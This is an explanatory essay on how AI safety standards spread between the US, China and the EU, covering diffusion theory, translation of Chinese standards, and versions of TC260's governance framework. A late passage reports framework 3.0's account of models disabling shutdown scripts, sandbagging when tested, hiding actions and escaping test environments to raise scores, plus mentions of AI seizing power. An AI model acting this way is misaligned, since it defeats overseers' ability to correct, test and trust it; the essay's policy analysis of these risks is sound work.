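# How Technical AI Safety Standards Spread Between Rival Countries

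## What an AI safety standard is and what it means for one to spread

An AI safety standard is a written specification of how developers should build, test or manage AI systems to prevent them from causing serious harm. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. Since ChatGPT launched in 2022, governments, standards committees and AI companies have produced many standards, along with looser statements of principle and a smaller body of law. The United States and China compete for the lead in AI, and both write safety rules for it. The European Union has fewer leading developers, but its broad AI law makes it a third rule-maker.

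Documents from one of the three places often resemble documents from another. It takes some work to find out whether one government took a rule from the other, and more work to find out whether companies in all three places must meet the same minimum requirements.

### From principle to law

The example used throughout is a rule that, before a company releases a new AI model, someone must test whether it would help a person make a biological weapon. Governments can write this rule in several forms, some of which specify more than others.

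A principle states an aim, such as guarding against the misuse of AI in biology, but doesn't specify a test that a developer could fail. A technical standard sets out steps that a company can follow and an auditor can check, including when the test takes place, who runs it and what records they keep. The evaluation method is the test itself, including its questions, grading and comparison group. A testing regime determines which models are tested, who sees the results and what happens after a bad result. A law requires developers to take part and penalizes those that don't.

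*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) sorts such texts into hard law, meaning legislation and regulation, and soft law, which includes standards, certifications, codes of conduct and principles. A testing regime can fall into either category. In the EU, a code of practice helps developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. For the riskiest models, the code's safety chapter focuses on assessing risk before a model reaches the market, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The American counterpart is an executive order of June 2026, which asks companies to give the government up to 30 days with a frontier model (one at or near the highest capability of its time) before release, though companies may decline, as Cameron (2026) reported in *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*.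 The tests cover the ability to carry out cyberattacks, not biology. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it.

The evaluation method is the least settled of these forms. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews the field and finds that small changes in the wording of a prompt can shift a model's score considerably, and that nobody can list in advance every way a model might do harm. It also cites the researcher Righetti, who argues that a model that does badly on a biology test is probably safe in that respect, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous, because answering questions about biology is a long way from making a weapon. Righetti would prefer tests strong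 enough to persuade policymakers, such as a randomised trial of whether non-experts could make one. Two countries could therefore both report testing for biological weapons risk even if one used only a set of biology questions and the other ran a randomised trial.

### Who writes the standards

In China, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, TC260, does most of the drafting. It works under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes the CAC as the country's most powerful regulator of the internet, data and AI.

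In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, issues voluntary guidance on AI risk, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models. In Europe, CEN, which covers general standards, and CENELEC, which covers electrical ones, write "harmonised" standards at the European Commission's request. Once the EU has officially cited one of these standards, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law.

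The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) set international standards, and their members are national standards bodies. Chinese, American and European delegates draft and vote together in the two organizations' joint AI subcommittee, SC 42.

### Why governments take up each other's rules

Political scientists call the spread of rules between countries policy diffusion. The standard account comes from Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), who examined why so many countries turned to free markets and democracy in the late twentieth century in *Introduction: The International Diffusion of Liberalism*. They define diffusion as occurring when other countries' earlier choices systematically shape a government's decisions. In *Transnational diffusion*, Gilardi (2012) cautions that diffusion is a process and that growing similarity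 is only one of its possible results. This distinction matters a good deal for AI, because a government can study a foreign rule closely and decide to do something else.

Simmons and her co-authors distinguish four mechanisms and propose a test for each.

**Learning** means that evidence from abroad changes what officials believe will work. If learning is happening, measurable success in one country should make adoption elsewhere more likely. The AI Office's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes something like this when it says that international approaches and industry best practice continued to inform the experts who drafted it. But success is hard to observe here because no one can count the biological attacks that a test prevented. Officials can therefore learn from abroad whether a test is feasible and what it costs, but much less about whether it makes anyone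 safer.

**Emulation** means adopting a policy because respected peers have done so, or because experts have come to regard it as what a responsible government does. AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models, are probably an example. Scholefield and colleagues record that by early 2025 the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada each had one or something similar. Yet the UK's institute had said that evaluations could not certify a system as safe. Governments were copying the institution before anyone had shown how well it worked, which fits emulation better than learning, though officials may also have wanted in-house expertise.

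**Competition** occurs when a government adjusts its rules for fear of losing investment or export sales to a country with more attractive ones. In January 2025 the new Trump administration revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety and replaced it with one focused on American dominance and economic competitiveness, as Faveri and colleagues describe. That shows a competitive motive, but a general wish to win is not enough to establish diffusion. Simmons and colleagues require a link between a country's change of policy and the policies of its particular competitors. Competition can also lead to stricter rules, when exporters have to meet the tougher requirements of a large market such as the EU.

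**Coercion** requires a stronger party that changes the incentives of a weaker one. To demonstrate it, a researcher has to identify who applied the pressure, show that they wanted the policy that was adopted, and trace how the pressure reached the weaker party. Gilardi describes two main settings for coercion. The International Monetary Fund and the World Bank tie their loans to economic reforms, and the EU requires countries that want to join to adopt its law, which now includes the AI Act. It is hard to see what would give the United States or China similar leverage over the other, since neither depends on the other the way a candidate country depends on the EU.

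In the fields that political scientists have studied most, the evidence is stronger for some of these mechanisms than for others. Garrett, Dobbin and Simmons reviewed a set of studies from these fields and found strong support for competition and emulation, but doubted that governments ever gather enough information for fully rational learning. Their evidence on competition comes from areas such as taxation and investor protection, where investors can see directly how a rule affects their returns. It is unclear whether a requirement to test AI models for biological weapons knowledge affects investment in the same way.

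### Copying and parallel invention

Similar rules do not prove that one country copied another. In 1889 the statistician Francis Galton, commenting on a paper that compared marriage customs across societies, asked how many of the societies had inherited their customs from a common source. Social scientists call this Galton's problem. The opposite mistake is to infer copying when governments have responded separately to the same conditions, which Holzinger and Knill (2005), in *Causes and conditions of cross-national policy convergence*, compare to people all opening their umbrellas in the same rainstorm. *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion* (Volden, Ting and Carpenter, 2008) compares a model in which governments learn from each other's experiments with one in which each learns only from its own. The two models produce such similar patterns that much of the accepted evidence for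 diffusion could have come from governments acting alone.

A small piece of algebra shows why the two are so hard to separate. Braun and Gilardi (2006), in *Taking 'Galton's Problem' Seriously*, suppose that a government values a policy at its payoff *U* (in votes, and in closeness to what the government wants) multiplied by its effectiveness, a number between 0 and 1. Call the effectiveness of the old policy *m* and that of the new one *n*. Reform costs *C* and succeeds with probability *p*; if it fails, the old policy stays. Trying is then worth *p·n·U*(new) + (1 − *p*)·*m·U*(old) − *C*, and the government tries only if this exceeds *m·U*(old), the value of doing nothing. Rearranged, the condition is:

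*n·U*(new) − *m·U*(old) > *C*/*p*

Coercion changes the payoffs by attaching rewards or penalties to a policy. Learning changes the government's estimate of effectiveness. But a change in the world also affects effectiveness. When a new generation of models can coach a novice through laboratory work, *m* falls at about the same time in every country whose existing rules ignore the danger. A ministry would then have good reason to order a test even if it had never read a foreign document.

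Parallel invention can explain only some similarities between standards because, as Braun and Gilardi observe, it assumes that the problem has a solution sensible people would reach separately. Testing a model for biological knowledge before release is such a solution. Shared arbitrary details are better evidence of borrowing, since people working separately are less likely to choose the same ones. Biden's 2023 order imposed reporting duties on developers who used more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train a model, and SB 1047, a California bill that the governor later vetoed, used the same figure. Nothing in the technology singles out that number, so the match suggests borrowing within the United States. The EU's AI Act has the same kind of threshold but sets it at 10²⁵. The figures alone are not enough to tell whether the Europeans borrowed the idea and changed the number or arrived at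 a threshold by themselves.

Statistical studies of diffusion can draw on well over a hundred countries, but AI safety has only three main rule-makers, so researchers have to rely on documents. Four kinds of evidence are worth looking for.

- **Citation.** This is the most direct kind. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, states in METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) that its template for companies draws primarily on the EU's code. In a later version METR (2025) goes further and marks which passages derive from SB 53, a California law on frontier AI.
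- **Shared wording.** Venezuela once copied a Mexican list of tax havens so faithfully that the Venezuelan text referred to the wishes of the Mexican legislature. The Mexican list had included Venezuela, which thus blacklisted itself. Gilardi retells the story, and few cases are as clear.
- **Timing.** A later text cannot have influenced an earlier one, so dates can rule copying out. They cannot establish it. Drafters also need to be able to read what they copy: the White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) the following month. Foreign governments could imitate the decision to test, but hardly the test.
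- **Drafters' own statements.** These need reading with an eye to motive. The drafters of the EU code refer to the article of the AI Act that directs them to international approaches, so their acknowledgement may owe something to their mandate. Between rivals the incentive probably runs the other way, and silence about a foreign source is weak evidence that there was none.

### Four depths of adoption

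Even when one country has clearly copied another's standard, it may have copied only part of it. It may adopt the vocabulary, the test method, the pass threshold or the enforcement, and adopting one of these does not settle the others.

| Depth | What a country takes over | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | The names and categories of risk | Official guidance lists help with biological weapons among the dangers of AI |
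| Test method | The way of measuring the risk | Testers compare how far novices get with the model and without it |
| Pass threshold | The result that counts as too dangerous | Release must wait if the model raises the novices' success rate by more than a set amount |
| Enforcement | The power to make the result matter | A regulator can block the release or fine the developer |

Suppose country A has risk categories, a test, a threshold for the results, and an agency that can stop a release. Officials in country B translate the risk categories and publish them as guidance. Some of B's laboratories then adopt the test, since the method is public and useful to them. But B's government sets no threshold, so each laboratory decides for itself what an alarming result means, and no agency can stop a release. The two countries now share a concern and a method, but a developer in B can still release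 a model that A would have kept off the market.

In September 2025 TC260 published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which warns that AI could spread knowledge of biological weapons and recommends keeping sensitive material on them out of training data. The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to NIST's guidance on AI risk, which is not binding either, but they expect China to turn its text into binding standards much faster than the United States would. The American testing order of 2026 goes further in one respect, since it provides for a method and a threshold, but it covers cyber capabilities and participation is voluntary.

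Research on other subjects suggests that a gap between what countries adopt and what they do is normal. Holzinger and Knill call the adoption of a programme a poor predictor of its implementation. Many countries ratified international labour treaties that guarantee welfare rights, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries, according to work that Simmons and colleagues cite. The poorer countries lacked the means to carry out the treaties and had not necessarily signed in bad faith. For the United States and China, a lack of money would be a smaller obstacle than each country's reluctance to restrain its own companies while the other's go ahead.

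### What a common floor would be

A common safety floor is the set of safety requirements that every leading jurisdiction actually applies to its developers. A related idea in European law is minimum harmonisation, under which countries may set stricter rules than the agreed level but not looser ones. An AI safety floor would need no treaty, because it depends on which requirements the jurisdictions apply, whether or not they have agreed on them.

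The floor includes only what all the governments in fact require. If one government requires a biological weapons test by law, another invites developers to take one, and a third mentions the danger in its guidance, all three have adopted the vocabulary, but the floor contains no required test. An unenforced law does not add to the floor either.

A floor can also form without diffusion. Three governments could separately adopt the same requirement, each alarmed by its own companies' models. They could also copy one another's vocabulary for years without any floor forming. This difference matters to anyone who wants to raise the floor, because if governments are mostly reacting on their own to the same technology, giving them better access to each other's documents will change little.

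## Translation and contact between experts

An official who wants to borrow from a foreign safety standard must read it or rely on someone who can. Few American or European officials read Chinese, so a Chinese document usually reaches them after someone selects it, a translator chooses English words for its terms, a publisher circulates the result, and an adviser or drafter cites it. The route into Chinese is similar but shorter, since many Chinese specialists read English.

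### Chinese standards in English

The Chinese authorities issued GB/T 45654, China's national standard on the basic safety of generative AI services, on 25 April 2025. TC260 put the text on its website on 30 June, and the standard took effect on 1 November. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, dates its English version to 28 May 2026, thirteen months after the standard was issued. Until then, readers who relied on CSET had only the May 2024 draft. The final text has much more detail on matters such as keeping personal information out of training data, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026).

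TC260 accounts for only two of the thirteen months. The other eleven passed on the English side, where earlier documents had moved much faster. The first in the series, CSET's translation of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), appeared four weeks after the Chinese draft. The dates below come from that translation, the 2026 translation and a list CSET compiled in December 2025.

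| Document | Published in Chinese | Translated | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safety requirements, draft technical document | October 2023 | 8 November 2023 | 4 weeks |
| Basic safety requirements, final technical document | 29 February 2024 | 4 April 2024 | 5 weeks |
| Basic safety requirements, draft national standard | 17 May 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 6½ months |
| Guidelines for China's system of AI standards | 2 July 2024 | 1 October 2025 | 15 months |
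| Data-labelling standard, draft | 3 April 2024 | 28 October 2025 | 19 months |
| Training-data standard, draft | 3 April 2024 | 7 November 2025 | 19 months |
| GB/T 45654, final national standard | 30 June 2025 | 28 May 2026 | 11 months |

Some translations are delayed because China has not published the original text. CSET found that China's standards body now often withholds the full text of new generative AI standards for months. China finalised its standards on data labelling and training data in April 2025, but by 19 December CSET had still not found a public copy of either. Translators could work only from the drafts, which were by then twenty months old.

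Texts are chosen for translation fairly haphazardly. CSET takes requests from the public. Readers of ChinAI, a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeff Ding translates Chinese writing on AI, vote on what he translates next. In one vote, they chose a research report by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state institute, over an article about people who resist AI, which Ding preferred. A translator's oversights can matter as much as readers' choices. Ding told readers that CAICT's safety tests had shrunk to little more than checks for made-up answers, then corrected this in a later issue after finding detailed tests of coding models.

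Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, summarises and comments on documents instead of translating them in full. It sent out four briefs under the title AI Safety in China in September and October 2026, including one on version 3.0 of TC260's framework. Its staff also help to run and write up some of the expert meetings they report on, which gives them unusually good access and a stake in the exchange's success.

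Machine translation could have given anyone a rough English version of GB/T 45654 in July 2025. CSET adds carefully chosen terms and notes explaining those choices, but the notes are sometimes lost when a translation is copied. AGORA, an online archive of AI rules, carries a plain-text copy of CSET's 2024 translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)*, with a warning that footnotes and translators' notes may be missing.

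Most of the visible citations of these translations come from other analysts. For example, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (2025), by Singer, Elmgren and Guest, cites CSET's English text of China's 2021 ethical norms for AI. Such citations show that Western specialists on China use the translations, but they are not evidence that anyone writing an American or European standard has borrowed from one.

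### Foreign work in Chinese

In the other direction, the Chinese experts who read foreign work are much closer to the people who draft standards. CAICT belongs to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and plays a central part in China's AI standards, safety tests and company commitments. The report that Ding's readers chose had four authors, whose affiliations included CAICT, the ministry and the Ministry of Public Security. According to ChinAI, their foreign sources included a working paper on evading models' safeguards from CISPA, a German cybersecurity centre; the Open Worldwide Application Security Project's list of ten critical vulnerabilities in language models; and Stanford University's AI Index. Tencent's research institute had picked out the same list of vulnerabilities, so the list has probably become a common reference among Chinese specialists.

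The paper sometimes relies on its sources uncritically. It presents KawaiiGPT, a black-market hacking tool, as a sign of how far open-source software lowers the barrier to misuse, but Ding found an analysis that calls the tool technically underwhelming. It also reports that DeepSeek's model beat ChatGPT at Chinese chess by convincing it that the rules had changed. Ding thinks the game was ordinary chess and notes that a YouTube chess channel had covered it.

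CAICT reads widely but has not adopted foreign priorities. In a November 2025 report, it compared Chinese and foreign safety benchmarks and found that their testing approaches overlap but their subjects differ. Foreign testers concentrate on frontier risks and malicious intent, while Chinese testers focus on whether a model complies with domestic law, policy and values. CAICT ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it considered it unlikely in the near term, and it left out CBRN risks. Concordia, which summarised the report in AI Safety in China, found that omission surprising because CAICT's president had earlier stressed CBRN risks.

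TC260 also publishes in English itself. It issued the first version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in Chinese and English in September 2024, as AI Safety in China reported at the time. Chinese developers don't need an English text, so its readers must be abroad, and are probably diplomats, delegates to international standards bodies and foreign customers of Chinese AI companies. The choice of document fits that guess, since the framework sets out China's general position on AI risks. For GB/T 45654, which supports the vetting of AI services in China, the drafters supplied only an English title, and CSET had to arrange its own translation of the requirements.

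### One word for "safety" and "security"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security". Engineers writing in English usually use "safety" for protection against accidents and unforeseen failures and "security" for protection against deliberate attack, so a translator of a Chinese standard has to choose between the two words.

The English title that GB/T 45654 gives itself includes the phrase "Basic security requirements". CSET changed "security" to "safety" because, its online introduction explains, the drafters were mainly concerned with accidents and not with abuse or sabotage. An American official who reads "security" is likely to expect rules about hacking and stolen data, especially since the title begins with "Cybersecurity Technology", and may pass the document to a colleague who handles computer networks. To an official who reads "safety", the standard seems to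 belong with the policies of Anthropic or the British government's AI institute, and the two countries appear to be working on the same problem.

Both readers would miss that violations of "core socialist values" come first in the standard's list of 31 risks. The standard applies primarily to services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. A chatbot's criticism of the Communist Party is neither an accident nor an attack. CSET's preference for "safety" was reasonable, but the English word doesn't normally cover political censorship.

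This has led to disagreement over how close the two countries are. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI *anquan*, which the official English version translates as "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw a "strong similarity" between the pledge and international thinking about catastrophic risks. Alex Colville objects in China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) that ten of the seventeen companies also contributed to the standard with political security at the top. He concludes that the signatories probably understood the pledge in the same way. The overlap is good evidence that these companies use the broad meaning of *anquan*, but weaker evidence of what they meant in the pledge, because a company can help write censorship rules and still worry about biological weapons.

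Translators have no settled convention for *anquan*. Stanford's DigiChina project rendered it as "security" in *Key Chinese Think Tank's "AI Security White Paper" (Excerpts)* (2019). Ding writes "safety/security", and Concordia generally writes "safety". CSET has used both words for the same standard. It published the draft training-data standard as *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, then called the final version "Security Specifications" in its 2026 translation of GB/T 45654. The choice can also affect research that looks purely quantitative. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a computer-aided comparison of American, European and Chinese policy texts, counts 196 uses of *anquan* and translates it simply as "safety".

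Chinese readers also lose the distinction between safety and security when a translator uses *anquan* for both words. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which many took as a shift in priorities, but the change disappears in such a translation. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) opens with this example and proposes that Chinese engineers keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* (安保), a term from public protection and international relations, for security. This would help with future documents if committees such as TC260 adopted it.

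### The people who meet

Experts who meet can ask each other what a term means. The most regular meetings between Chinese and Western scientists on this subject are the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, both Turing Award winners, founded the series in October 2023 with Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University. There have been five dialogues, in Oxford, Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

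The participants' proposals have become more specific. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, which a state-backed Chinese academy co-hosted, they called for "red lines" that no AI system should cross, as *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records. In Venice they proposed requiring developers to show their own governments that a system would not cross those lines, for instance by copying itself or deceiving its creators, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. In London in April 2026 they asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds of cyberattack capability that would trigger testing before release. They wanted the thresholds "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone".

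The Chinese public can read the full London statement in an official translation, which appears beside the English in Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026). The translation keeps the thresholds, the testing and the legal compact, but changes a few details. "Domestic capacity" to evaluate models becomes *zizhu* capacity, a word that Chinese industrial policy uses for technological self-reliance. In the closing appeal, "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" becomes hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. IDAIS has demonstrably passed on a set of detailed proposals that scientists on both sides have signed, but governments have not yet enacted the legal compact.

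The founding of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a clearer case of an idea crossing a border. Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, with Chinese officials and scientists present. Singer and colleagues trace what followed, drawing on dozens of interviews. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, Chinese panellists responded warmly when the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. Rival groups then put themselves forward for the role, and some already claimed the title on their websites. CnAISDA debuted alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying described it as equivalent to other countries' institutes.

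CnAISDA only partly copies the British institute. A document from its launch lists evaluation, research and standard-setting as the work of AI safety institutes, much as the British institute had described its own functions. But CnAISDA links existing organisations, including CAICT and Tsinghua, and doesn't appear to test models itself. When Singer and colleagues wrote in mid-2025, they could identify no staff or budget belonging to CnAISDA itself, while Britain's institute had more than 100 people and £50 million a year. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English.

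CnAISDA also presented itself a little differently in each language. Its English name puts "safety" before "development" and its Chinese name reverses the order, which Singer and colleagues suggest was meant to suit each audience. In the launch document, which they reprint in both languages, the English text calls for governments and scientists to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic risks, while the Chinese text asks for early warnings without mentioning thresholds. An English reader could think that the Chinese side had endorsed thresholds, meaning test results that would count as too dangerous.

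It is less certain whether these experts have changed policy inside China. Singer and colleagues think they may have, because the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, called for risk-warning and emergency-response systems after a study session on AI in April 2025. Zheng Nanning, the expert who briefed that session, warned three months later that AI could escape control by improving itself, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. So the leadership could have heard such worries from an adviser at home, regardless of what was happening abroad. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, however, says academic debate has little influence on policymaking.

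The International AI Safety Report, which the governments at Bletchley commissioned, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how well safeguards work. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD each nominated a member of its advisory panel, according to Bengio, Clare and Prunkl's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Chinese scientists helped to oversee the first edition, and a member of Concordia's staff helped to write it. Within three weeks of the second edition's release, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai discussed it in Liu and Yuan's *Bengio Leads 2026 International AI Safety Report* (2026). The report gives readers in rival countries the same account of the evidence, but it sets no rules for developers. Even so, the United States commented on drafts of the 2026 edition and then declined to back the final text, as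 Bengio confirmed in remarks quoted in Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026). Bengio called the refusal largely symbolic.

In May 2026, Singapore hosted the second of its scientific exchanges on AI safety, where people from Alibaba, Huawei and CAICT worked on a common text with people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The result, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), lists more than 100 contributors from thirteen countries, all in a personal capacity. They include staff of the EU's AI Office and of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes, but nobody from CAISI, the American one. The contributors agreed on research priorities, including measuring how much a model would help a would-be attacker and pairing the result with a practical threshold for unacceptable risk, but they didn't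 specify that threshold. A companion report compares American, Chinese, Singaporean and EU rules for AI agents and adds technical practices from industry, which makes it useful to anyone drafting a standard in any of those places.

The Singapore meeting probably included people who draft standards. Three names on its list, Pan Xudong, Meng Lingyu and Xu Jia, match names among the main drafters of GB/T 45654. The meeting came a year too late to influence that standard, but it could influence the next one.

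The group of experts is also small. All four founders of IDAIS sit on the steering committee in Singapore, along with Xue Lan, who helped build CnAISDA. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, and Zhang was one of its senior advisers. Agreement among the resulting documents partly reflects the views of the same few people, so, as in Galton's problem, the documents are not fully independent evidence that China and the West are converging.

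### What a reader abroad cannot learn

Reading is the easiest way to learn from a rival because it requires no invitation or trust and can continue when relations are bad. Meetings are easier to block. The US export blacklist includes the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which is a member of CnAISDA and co-hosted the second IDAIS meeting. American legislators have also proposed restrictions on joint AI research with China.

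A written standard conveys little of the skill involved in testing. GB/T 45654 requires developers to keep a bank of test questions, and a foreign reader can easily copy that requirement. But it takes practice to write questions that expose a model's weaknesses and to judge borderline answers. Small changes in wording can also shift a model's score, so two laboratories could follow the same written method and get different results. People learn these skills by working together, as Singapore and the Beijing academy have done in a joint red-teaming exercise (attacking a model to find its flaws), but most of the expert meetings have produced documents instead.

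Readers also can't tell from the text whether anyone obeys it. CSET doubts that Chinese regulators can enforce the stricter parts of GB/T 45654 while companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. ChinAI points out that CAICT publishes test results, but mostly without naming the models.

Outsiders can check some things directly. China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend Uyghur cultural preservation exchange programmes, a subject treated as a threat to national unity in sample test questions for the standard. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek gave stock replies about the government's support for minority cultures and named no programmes. Alibaba's model named some and also praised the government's own initiatives. This is reasonable evidence that political controls affect what users see, though the sample was small, with only three chatbots and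 one question. A foreign government would need access to the companies' records to find out whether the developers had screened their training data as the standard requires, or what tests they had run before release.

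## What China's AI safety standards took from abroad

Foreign readers can't easily check whether companies obey a Chinese standard, but they can compare its wording with that of older foreign documents. TC260 has revised its main AI document every year since 2024, which gives them plenty of text to compare. The Chinese and foreign texts are most similar in their lists of risks. They have less in common where they are more specific, and the numerical requirements for Chinese companies have no obvious foreign source.

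### From framework to registration

A Chinese AI safety standard usually starts with a framework, a non-binding document in which TC260 lists risks and ways to reduce them. TC260 then plans the standards needed to carry out the framework. It released a draft plan in January 2025, four months after its first framework, according to Sheehan and Singer. Working groups then propose individual standards, and companies, universities and state bodies draft them. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), the full text of GB/T 45654, lists 41 drafting organisations, all Chinese, including DeepSeek, Huawei's cloud business and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

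After public comment, the finished text becomes either a recommended national standard (GB/T) or a mandatory one (GB). The two differ less in practice than these labels suggest. Rules in force since August 2023 require a company to register a generative AI service with the CAC and submit a safety assessment if the service could shape public opinion. In February 2024, TC260 published a technical document on how to carry out that assessment, as CSET's translation shows. GB/T 45654 was developed from this document and supports the same registration. A company could in principle ignore a recommended standard, but it would then have to satisfy the regulator in some other way.

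The labelling rules went from framework to binding standard in under a year. In September 2024, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) called for standards on "explicit and implicit labels" for AI output. The resulting mandatory standard, GB 45438, took effect in September 2025. It requires a notice that people can see or hear and a hidden mark in the file's metadata.

TC260 reorganised its AI work in spring 2026. It set up a working group on AI security under Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. The group's 89 members include the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European-funded project that follows Chinese standards and promotes European ones in China. Membership lets these firms join drafters' discussions of new standards, but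 it doesn't show how much influence they have. A second new group tracks international cybersecurity standards and compares them with Chinese ones, which makes studying foreign standards a formal part of the committee's work.

### Three versions of the framework

TC260 publishes its AI Safety Governance Framework each September, during China's national cybersecurity week. Geopolitechs compares version 1.0 to a declaration and version 2.0 to an instruction manual. The drafters first mentioned several dangers briefly, near the end of a list, but over three years have made them central to the document.

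Version 1.0 already warned that AI could help people make nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles. It advised developers to keep sensitive data on these weapons out of training sets and to trace how their systems were ultimately used, but it gave no test or threshold. Version 2.0, in 2025, mostly added explanation, although Sheehan and Singer count weapons misuse among the risks it introduced. It acknowledged that models train on broad collections of text that may include basic weapons knowledge, as China Daily (2025) reported. It also said that extremists might get at this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. The opening principles of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) call for research into agreed guidelines on catastrophic risks.

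Version 1.0 said little about open-weight models. It noted that flaws in a foundation model can pass to the products built on it, and otherwise encouraged open-source sharing. Version 2.0 contained what Sheehan and Singer call the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks, including the worry that criminals could use open models to train malicious ones. Sheehan and Singer found its remedy unsatisfying because it amounted to a call for better assessment of inherited flaws.

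Version 3.0 compares open and closed models. Users can remove or weaken an open model's safeguards, and nobody can repair every copy at once. Vendors alone design the safeguards of closed models, and outsiders can hardly audit them. Both criticisms are fair, and they also suit a country whose developers have promoted open weights partly on the grounds that security teams can inspect and modify them, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) notes. An interviewer on Chinese state television said that version 3.0 also prohibits certain acts in downloading and using open models, according to a transcript in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Such rules would affect a model's users more than the company that published it.

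The treatment of loss of control has changed the most. In 2024 the drafters listed it last under "ethical risks", as a possibility that AI would "in the future" acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power. In 2025 they added a principle on preventing loss of control and an appendix that put human control first, with circuit breakers for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a law professor listed among the drafters of the February 2024 technical document, wrote that this brought existential risks into policy considerations.

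By 2026 the drafters were citing unnamed industry reports of things that models had already done. According to these reports, some models altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working after an order to shut down. Other models detected that they were being tested and deliberately did worse, or hid what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores.

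Version 1.0 doesn't mention agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, by name. Version 3.0 gives them their own risk category, which covers misuse of identities and permissions, faulty planning, compromised tools and corrupted memory, and an appendix of about nine pages on managing these risks. Version 1.0 also mentions self-replication but not self-improvement. The preface to version 3.0 says that models show signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development, and asks whether humans could lose the ability to predict and control the speed and direction of progress.

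The subject has since reached a more senior publication, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. A November 2026 article there warned that AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival in an "intelligence explosion", a term the British mathematician I. J. Good coined in 1965. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. It also cautions that some may read the article as the journal's own view, and notes that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

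### A sentence from an American order

The closest match with a foreign text is a sentence about weapons in version 1.0. President Biden's order of October 2023 had defined a class of "dual-use" models that posed serious risks. Such models could, for example, substantially lower the barrier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" CBRN weapons, or enable powerful cyberattacks on a wide range of potential targets by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

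Ten months later TC260 warned, under the heading of dual-use items and technologies, that AI could greatly reduce the skill non-experts need "to design, synthesize, acquire, and use" such weapons. The same sentence also covers cyber weapons that attack "a wide range of potential targets" by automatically discovering and exploiting vulnerabilities.

Both governments could easily have come to worry about biology and hacking on their own, but it is harder to explain that way why their texts use the same four verbs in the same order, apply them to the same non-experts, and then describe the same kind of cyberattack. TC260 cites no source. It supplied the English version itself, so a translator may have used familiar American phrases, but that would hardly explain why the ideas come in the same order.

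 The likeliest explanation is that the drafters had the American order in front of them.

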